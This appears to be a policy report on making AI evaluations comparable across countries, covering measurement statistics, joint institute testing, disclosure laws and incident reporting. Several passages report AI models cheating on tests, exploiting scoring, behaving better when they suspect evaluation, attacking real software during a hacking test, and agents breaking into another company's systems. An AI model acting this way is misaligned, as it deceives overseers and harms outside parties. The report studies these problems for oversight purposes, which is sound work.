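In an interlaboratory comparison, where several laboratories measure the same thing and compare their results, the organisers often calculate a *normalised error*. This is the gap divided by the combined expanded uncertainty. The expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard error, which gives a range of roughly 95% confidence. Here it is 6.9 points for A and 6.6 for B, so

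Eₙ = 8/√(6.9² + 6.6²) ≈ 0.84

Values up to 1 count as consistent, so these two results agree. A low value can also mean that the test was too small to detect a disagreement. With only 50 tasks each, the same two scores would give about 0.42, and with 1,000 tasks each they would give about 1.87, which is clearly inconsistent. A body using this measure would need to set a minimum number of tasks, or laboratories could pass by making imprecise measurements.

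A test can also have fewer usable tasks than it seems to. NAAIMES warns evaluators not to adjust their setup on the tasks they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping 20–30% for the result, though the split matters less when the set is very large. If a laboratory keeps 50 of its 200 tasks for the result, the standard error of a 60% score doubles to 6.9 points. Repeating the tasks only partly makes up for having fewer of them. Ten attempts at each of 200 tasks are less informative than 2,000 independent tasks, because a model that lacks the skill for a task will tend to fail it every time.

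The calculation has to change if both laboratories use the same 200 tasks. A hard task is then hard for both of them, so the luck of the selection largely cancels out. The right method is a paired analysis, which compares the two results task by task. Suppose the laboratories' results were as follows:

| | B: solved | B: failed |
|---|---|---|
| **A: solved** | 116 | 4 |
| **A: failed** | 20 | 60 |

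The scores are still 60% and 68%, but the laboratories disagree on only 24 tasks, of which B's setup alone solved 20 and A's alone solved 4. The standard error of the gap is now √(24 − 16²/200)/200, or about 2.4 points, where 16 is the difference between 20 and 4. The gap is more than three times that size. If neither laboratory had an advantage, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 500 comparisons. The same two scores looked consistent when the tasks were separate, but here they are strong evidence of a real difference in procedure. The 20 tasks that only B's setup solved may show what the difference is. For example, they might all need a tool that A forgot to install.

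### How physical measurement solved the problem

States founded the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) under the Metre Convention of 1875. Under a mutual recognition arrangement their directors signed in 1999, national measurement institutes recognise each other's measurement standards and calibration certificates. A factory can then use a certificate from its own country's institute when it sells abroad, and the customer doesn't have to repeat the measurements.

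The arrangement depends on *key comparisons*. In a comparison of mass, for instance, a pilot laboratory sends a metal weight to each participating institute in turn. Each institute measures it and reports a value and an uncertainty before seeing the others' results. The pilot laboratory measures the weight again periodically to check that it hasn't changed. Experts then calculate a reference value, and the BIPM publishes how far each institute's result was from it, with the uncertainty of that difference.

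Institutes also need a working quality system, and their peers review the measurement capabilities they claim before the BIPM lists those capabilities. Regional groups hold their own comparisons, which include a few institutes that took part in the global one. Those institutes' results link the regional comparison to the global one, so a small country can show that its measurements are equivalent without joining every global comparison.

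Users can see from the published differences how closely any two institutes agree, so the institutes don't have to get identical results. A government can also recognize a measurement without approving the product. For example, a regulator can accept that a foreign laboratory weighed a part correctly and still decide that the part is too heavy. Governments could likewise accept another country's AI scores while keeping their own thresholds.

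An AI version of a key comparison could begin with an open-weight model, because every laboratory can download the same files and check that they are identical. A secretariat would distribute a fixed set of tasks and instructions. The laboratories would submit their scores, uncertainties and logs before seeing anyone else's, and the secretariat would publish the differences and organise a search for their causes. Measurement experts have begun to take an interest in AI, but their work is still far from a key comparison. OIML listed a task group, under the international committee that supervises the BIPM, that is preparing an overview of AI regulation from the point of view of measurement.

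### Where the analogy fails

AI ability has no unit of measurement. Scientists define the kilogram through a constant of nature, but nothing similar defines what a score of 60% on a hacking test means, so the same score on another hacking test may represent much more or much less skill.

Octane ratings may be a better model than the kilogram. An octane number measures a fuel's resistance to knocking in a specified engine under specified conditions. The same petrol might get 95 on one of the two standard methods and 85 on the other. European pumps show the first number, while American pumps show the average of the two. This causes little trouble because the method behind each number is known. AI scores could work similarly if they were always reported with the test's name and edition and the setup used.

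A model may have learned the answers to a test from its training data, a problem that doesn't arise when laboratories test octane or compare metal weights. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar tasks, but 40 of the 200 tasks in a test have leaked into its training data. If it gets all 40 right, and 96 of the other 160, it will score 68%. Every laboratory that uses the test will find roughly the same inflated score, so the normalised error will show excellent agreement.

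Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private, as NAAIMES advises. According to CDO Magazine, a NIST testing programme will supply common datasets and scoring methods while keeping the test data out of reach of model training. Canada's AI safety institute recommended a similar compromise in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation department, ISED. According to the summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), evaluators would explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold dangerous datasets and details that could contaminate later tests.

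Secret tests are harder for outsiders to check, and a government may not trust questions that only a rival's laboratory has seen. An international body could collect tasks from several members, use each set for a limited time and then publish it. This would be expensive, because experts would have to keep writing new tasks of similar difficulty.

The third problem with the analogy is that a model's abilities change with its tools. Connecting a model to new software can make it much better at hacking, whereas a weight stays the same whatever equipment its owner buys. A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular setup on a particular date. A certificate would need to state the setup and the date, and an authority would need a rule for when a new tool or update requires another test.

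### The Network and its joint tests

The Network is the closest thing to a BIPM for AI, though it has no similar arrangement for recognising results. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to form it, and it began work that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

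The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in November 2024, around the time of the founding meeting in San Francisco. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model for academic knowledge, a tendency to invent facts not in a supplied text, and performance in several languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which describes the later agent tests, quotes a lesson from the earlier rounds: "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

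Singapore and Japan announced the report on the second exercise on 11 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety*. Members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using conversational prompts about several kinds of harm. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of automated grading both varied between languages.

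The third exercise, in July 2025, concerned agents, which are AI systems that plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), first published on 17 July, describes it. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity.

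*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the full results. For the fraud and leakage tests, members took tasks from public test sets, Kenya wrote ten new ones, and participants translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The exercise tested each model on 156 tasks in each language. Some were direct requests for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others were innocent requests involving a file or web page that contained a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were ordinary tasks with a trap, such as a request to publish a set of tweets, one of which contained a password.

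Singapore ran two models as agents, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Two other models graded the results, and people who knew the languages graded them separately. By the human grades, Model A behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B averaged about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only Model A did better in English.

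These figures come from a single run in each language. By the formula above, a score of 46% on 156 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences between languages could easily be due to chance. Seah and colleagues also noted that a 2% difference was only about three tasks. They found that translation errors sometimes broke the tools. For example, a translator might change a name in the task but not in the program the agent had to use.

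The two automated graders were not reliable enough to replace people. One disagreed with the human grade in about 23% of cases on average, and the other in about 28%. They were usually more lenient than the human graders, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the automated graders classified the request as harmless. If one country used human graders and another used a model, they could get very different scores for identical behaviour.

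People also disagreed, and members had to discuss whether it is acceptable to send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing their name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Seah and colleagues recommended settling such cases before the test. A glossary could help by supplying shared definitions, but countries with different privacy laws may want different answers.

For the cybersecurity tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Each then changed different settings. Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes. A higher temperature made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Korea had found no significant effect of temperature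 on Model A in the fraud and leakage tests, so an international body could not safely assume that one temperature would be fair to every model.

The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI. The tasks were still solvable in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

Few of these tests were strictly interlaboratory comparisons. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests, while the other members translated, graded and analysed. This helps find differences between languages, but it can't show whether Singapore and Korea would get the same result on the same model. The cybersecurity work was closer to an interlaboratory comparison because three laboratories started from a common baseline. A logical next step would be for all ten members to run one frozen model on the same tasks and publish the differences between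 their results.

Smaller groups have continued the work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (January 2026) reports that the Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether agents could complete ordinary office and customer-service tasks without leaking data.

### What the members have agreed

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network dropped "safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. Members that disagree about regulation may find it easier to work together on measurement, but this narrower purpose means that others must decide how safe a model should be.

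In February 2026 the members published eight areas of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists:

- Evaluators should state what they want to find out before they start.
- They should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test.
- They should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its expected performance in ordinary use, and choose settings to match.
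- They should check the quality of their work, for example by reading records of what the model did.
- They should describe each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should come with estimates of uncertainty and reflect realistic conditions.
- Tests should take account of different languages and cultures.

These eight principles are sensible, but two laboratories could follow them all and still get scores that can't be compared, because the principles don't specify a test, a budget or a number of runs. The members also left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to prioritise when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

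The July guidance, which members released at a meeting in Seoul, is much more specific. Members also published essays on some of the open questions. According to UK AISI, France's institute suggested that evaluators with limited resources should first ask which decision a result could change, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that people use a model together with its tools, filters and data sources, so evaluators need to test the whole system in realistic environments.

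The guidance covers only existing tests that software can grade automatically, mostly tests of ability. NAAIMES excluded attempts to defeat safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also left the special problems of testing agents to other documents, and members plan to work on agents next. The omitted tests would provide much of the evidence about loss of control and serious misuse, the risks that most concerned the Paris Declaration's signatories.

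Much of the July document builds on an American draft guide to automated testing. NIST, the parent organisation of CAISI, asked for comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. It acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". American technical work has therefore shaped what the other members recommend, even though the United States was absent from the third joint test.

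### Why comparable scores can still be misleading

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Laboratories can agree closely on a score and still all be wrong about what it means, as in the example of leaked tasks.

The third joint test's pass rates had this problem. In ordinary tasks with a trap, an agent failed if it couldn't operate the tools, even if it did nothing dangerous. In tasks with a hidden malicious instruction, an agent could pass by copying the instruction as ordinary text without understanding that it was an order. Lack of skill could therefore lower a model's safety score in one kind of task and raise it in another, and a more capable model might behave quite differently.

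Cheating is another threat to validity. NAAIMES lists models that search for answers online, find solution files left in the test environment or disable the checks on their work. UK AISI described a hacking test that had no honest solution because staff had set it up wrongly. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This did no damage but set off a security alert. If a model cheats successfully and nobody reads the logs, its score may look like evidence of a skill it doesn't have.

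Models also often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level in a few months.

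A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters most if it changes what the model does. In an informal experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The researcher called the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one task environment. But if the effect is real, two laboratories using identical prompts could agree on 7% and still badly underestimate how often the model cheats elsewhere.

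Test awareness doesn't always make models look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved the rate substantially in the other.

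The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's added line identified the test as a benchmark and also stated what it measured. The purpose a model infers for a test may therefore affect its score more than whether it detects that it is being tested. This complicates international comparisons, because a translated prompt or a different set of tools could suggest a different purpose. Laboratories could repeat a sample of tasks with the purpose stated correctly, stated incorrectly and left out. If the score changes a lot, they should report the range instead of a single figure.

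NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any remark suggesting that a model knows it is being tested, and to discuss how this awareness might affect the result. It also warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Counting such remarks therefore gives an incomplete measure of awareness, and a falling count could mean either that tests have become more realistic or that models have become less open about their reasoning.

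A model's bad behaviour can be harmful even if the model believes the situation is unreal. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a UK AISI hacking test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

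The best way to check a test is to compare its results with how the same model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen did this, and OpenAI has started to track the difference directly. National institutes would struggle to do this alone because developers hold most of the records of real use. An international body could ask developers to make the comparison by a common method, give the institutes a summary, and let them check a sample of the underlying cases.

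## What should AI developers disclose, and to whom?

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models: training records, test logs, data on real use, and versions that nobody outside the company has tried. They can't safely publish all of it, because details of how to bypass a safeguard would help attackers and details of training methods would help competitors. Disclosure rules therefore have to specify what a company must reveal and who receives each kind of information.

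### The public, national authorities and vetted experts

Members of the public, including customers, journalists and independent researchers, need to know what a company has promised and whether it has kept the promise. For that, they need its safety framework and a report on each model. A *model report*, which companies often call a system card, describes one model's abilities, the tests evaluators ran on it, the results and the safeguards.

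National authorities need information they can act on, including problems that a company would rather not make public. *Vetted experts* are outsiders, such as evaluators from a non-profit laboratory, whom a developer or an authority has cleared to see confidential material. They need the raw evidence because their job is to check whether it supports the company's conclusions.

A reasonable division would look like this:

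| Information | Public | National authority | Vetted experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text and earlier versions | Anything the company removed | Evidence that staff follow it |
| Model report | Abilities, main risks, safeguards, known limits | Unredacted report by the time of release | Data behind the main claims |
| Evaluation methods and results | Tests, setup, scores, uncertainty | Full results on dangerous abilities | Tasks, logs and graded answers |
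| Security measures | Level of protection and who checked it | Known weaknesses and breaches | Detailed settings, viewed at the company |
| Models used only internally | Whether any is clearly ahead of the released models | Abilities, uses and risk assessment | Internal records or direct access |

Many disclosure duties begin at release, so models that a company uses only internally are easy to overlook. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that such a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public record ends with the previous generation.

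### What the law requires now

Four laws cover much of this information. The EU's AI Act comes with a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply, and the code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the state has opened registration for the developers the act covers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

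| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Large developers publish it | Large developers publish it | Large developers publish it |
| Risk assessments | Full model report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Large developers publish summaries | Public disclosure | Public disclosure |
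| Outside check | Code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions | No audit duty; large developers state how far outsiders took part | No annual audit | Annual independent audit |

All four laws also require companies to report serious incidents, with different deadlines.

The three state laws resemble each other on purpose. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that California established the core disclosures, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent verification. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and the company has an interest in presenting the laws as a settled consensus. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would build on the state laws and override those covering the same risks. The laws do overlap, however, and an international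 template could start from what they share.

Several fields would be easy to merge. Californian and European officials both need the model's name, release date, intended uses, types of output, main risks, test results, safeguards, and the role of outside evaluators. A developer could fill in these fields once and send them to both.

Other fields conflict:

- **Recipient.** Under the European code, the AI Office gets the full model report, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires a public document but asks for much less detail.
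- **Risks.** The code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. In California, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and only if it arises in one of a few listed ways. Large-scale manipulation isn't one of them.
- **Internal use.** California's large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The European model report falls due when a model goes on the market, so a model that never leaves the company may never have one.
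- **Training details.** The AI Office can ask for a model's design, number of parameters, and the computing and energy used in training. SB 53 has no equivalent.

A template could handle these differences with a common core and a short annex for each jurisdiction. The core would list each risk once and mark which laws cover it. The template could not settle whether the public should see a full report, because that depends on how much each legislature trusts its officials to read it on the public's behalf.

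### The OECD's reporting framework

One international scheme already collects reports from developers in a common format. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of large democracies agreed the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The following year, the Italian presidency asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether organisations apply the code, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* reports that 20 organisations in 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire.

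The OECD launched the finished framework in February 2025. Its questions follow the code's 11 actions, and OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing among the subjects. Organisations answer in their own words and can update their answers each year. The OECD publishes the answers, but CADE noted that listing an organisation does not mean the OECD certifies or endorses it.

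The OECD now counts 25 reports in the first round. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Fujitsu, NTT and Salesforce were among those that filed, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Perset and Fialho Esposito reviewed submissions from 20 organisations for the OECD. They found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and that large technology companies tended to be further ahead. Tools for marking AI-made content were still uncommon outside a few large firms.

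These findings are based on what organisations wrote about themselves, and the OECD had no logs or test results to check the answers against. Only volunteers took part, so the reviewers couldn't tell how typical the practices were. The questions concern an organisation's policies rather than specific models, so a reader can learn that a company tests for cyber risks, but not what its newest model scored or whether the company tested it before release.

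Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. OECD (2026) described a simpler form that also covers AI agents and has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, and those that filed by 1 September would be in the next review. The OECD has since begun a series of articles on the new filings, starting with *Inside AI risk management* and then *Governing agentic AI*. It has also compared the form with the EU's rules in *Bridging frameworks*.

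The May list of pledges included Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP, the clothing retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google had both filed in the first round but were not on the list, though they could still submit later. The wider membership suits the OECD's aim of helping smaller organisations take part, but it is less useful to an authority that wants to compare a handful of frontier developers. That authority would need a longer form with questions about each model. The OECD could add one, since it already has the staff, the website and the companies' cooperation.

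### How much companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose, whether or not they have signed any commitments. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere check each company against 100 indicators and award one point for each indicator it meets. The indicators cover how the company builds a model, the model itself, and its use after release.

Each point has a written rule. For example, one indicator covers how a developer pays its main sources of licensed data. A company can earn the point by describing the payments or by stating that its contracts forbid it to do so, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. OpenAI did neither and scored zero. A good rule for redactions can likewise give credit for a clear account of what is missing and why.

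In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, 13 companies averaged about 40 points out of 100, compared with 58 for the companies in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Companies were least open about training data, training compute and the effects of their models after release.

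The average fell partly because the researchers added new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three scored below average. The index gives every indicator the same weight, so a company can gain as much from describing its data licences as from describing a test for dangerous abilities. A company can disclose nearly everything on the list, as IBM did in scoring 95, but IBM doesn't compete at the frontier and probably has fewer secrets to protect.

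### A minimum evaluation report

An evaluation report needs more detail than these schemes provide. OpenAI described what such a report should contain in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). It asks evaluators to start with the claim they want to support, which may be that a model can do something, that its safeguards can withstand an attack, or that one model outperforms another. The right setup depends on the claim, as with the fixed and open rounds described earlier.

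The table presents OpenAI's list as a form, filled in for an invented model. It adds a field for the result and a last field for anything the developer withholds.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Estimates the most this model can do in hacking; does not compare it with others |
| Task content | 120 private tasks on finding and exploiting flaws in web software |
| System tested | Model version and date, highest reasoning setting, safeguards off |
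| Tools and harness | Command line and browser; software that retries failed steps and shortens long histories |
| Elicitation | Three weeks of adjusting the setup on separate tasks |
| Resources | One attempt per task, up to 50 million tokens each; time and cost per solved task |
| Validity checks | Staff read all logs, rejected 6 of 54 successes as cheating, and found no refusals or leaked answers |
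| Result | 48 of 120 tasks solved: 40%, standard error 4.5 points; still rising at the largest budget |
| Withheld | Task texts, which could help attackers and spoil later tests; a national AI institute has read them |

The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it try again. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tests when the harness condensed earlier steps so that the model kept the relevant details.

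Disclosures of test results should have a separate field for the resources the model was given. In UK AISI tests that OpenAI cites, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the higher limit. OpenAI therefore recommends calling a score a lower bound when this happens. It also suggests reporting the expected cost per success, since an attacker may not mind a low success rate if attempts are cheap.

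Validity checks can change a result just as much. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting the scoring, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A disclosure form with space for a score but not for this correction would have left readers with the 13-hour figure.

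Other people evaluate OpenAI's models, so an international body shouldn't adopt the company's list unchanged. OpenAI asks for at least one baseline run of its models in Codex, its own coding agent. That makes sense for Codex users, but an international form should record which harness was used without favouring any company's product. OpenAI also makes the disclosures subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", which could excuse leaving almost any field blank. The Network's July guidance for third-party evaluators is a second starting point that governments have already accepted.

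Private organisations may write a disclosure form before an international institution does. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia will turn international standards into criteria that assessors can apply. The institution could adopt such criteria instead of drafting its own, provided that governments and independent evaluators could amend them.

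### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Companies object that a detailed report could give away commercial secrets or help people do harm. Both concerns are legitimate. A training method loses commercial value as competitors discover it, so a company could publish it after a year or two. Waiting doesn't make it safe to publish a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous. The public can still learn that a model failed a biological safety test without seeing the questions or the answers.

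California allows developers to redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. That text helps an investigator later, but until then only someone who has read it, such as a vetted expert, can tell whether the missing passage would have changed the conclusion.

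From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw forecasts for a future model (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic, though the company supplied free tokens for the work.

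They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld items included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

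The public can still check part of the argument. METR published its analysis of a combined benchmark score, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the rest of its case for settling on about two, and METR acknowledged that they must do so more than would be ideal. Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

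METR's access also showed how a public report can differ from a private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to two, the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. People who saw only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

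Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Its terms have become more favourable to evaluators. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, which was published in September, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. In the later assessment, METR controlled its own conclusions and Anthropic could only redact. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

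The arrangement still depends on the company. Partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work.

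A standing body could reduce this dependence by setting terms for redaction before work starts. A developer would give a reason for each removal, the evaluator would state whether the conclusion depends on the removed material, and each commercial redaction would expire on a set date unless the developer renewed it. If the two disagreed, a national authority could read the passage and decide, so the body would not need to hold the secrets. The authority would need legal power to see them, however. Mowshowitz has backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for information like this.

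### Does a form encourage box-ticking?

A company can complete every field in a disclosure form and still make a weak case. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such surveys unreliably. An official checking only for blank fields would have missed these weaknesses, because it took a specialist to recognize them.

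A standard form makes it easier for specialists to find weak points. If every developer had to report its sample size, for example, readers could spot a small sample without asking the company. The institution could also publish a few completed reports with experts' comments. It could delete fields that nobody uses. Otherwise the form will tend to grow, because officials have little reason to remove questions and companies with large legal departments can cope with long forms.

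A company can pass an audit of whether it followed its safety framework even if the framework sets its thresholds too high. OpenAI's blueprint therefore proposes periodic technical assessments of the largest developers in addition to annual compliance audits. The assessments would cover security, powerful models used inside the company, and progress towards AI that improves itself. CAISI would certify the assessors and receive their findings, but the blueprint does not specify how much of the findings the public or other governments would see.

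## How should serious AI incidents be defined and reported across borders?

An incident report covers a single event, often an unexpected one, and other governments may need it within days. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. European rules probably required OpenAI to report the break-in, but California officials concluded that state law did not.

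### What counts as an incident

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposes definitions for the OECD. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so a near miss is a hazard. A *serious incident* involves a death or serious harm of the same kinds, and each country can decide what counts as serious.

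The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same list to define a "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Perset and Aranda deliberately aligned their wording with the draft Act, and the European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance that it wanted incident monitoring to match the OECD's framework wherever possible. However, the Act does not require reports of hazards. The code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further by setting a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

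The American state laws use a different term, "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define it identically. It covers four kinds of event:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
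- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only deception can count before anyone has come to harm.

| Text | Who reports, and to whom | First report due |
|---|---|---|
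| OECD definitions | Nobody has to report | None |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it, to the same offices | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
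| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to any appropriate agency, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers that the act covers, to the state | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

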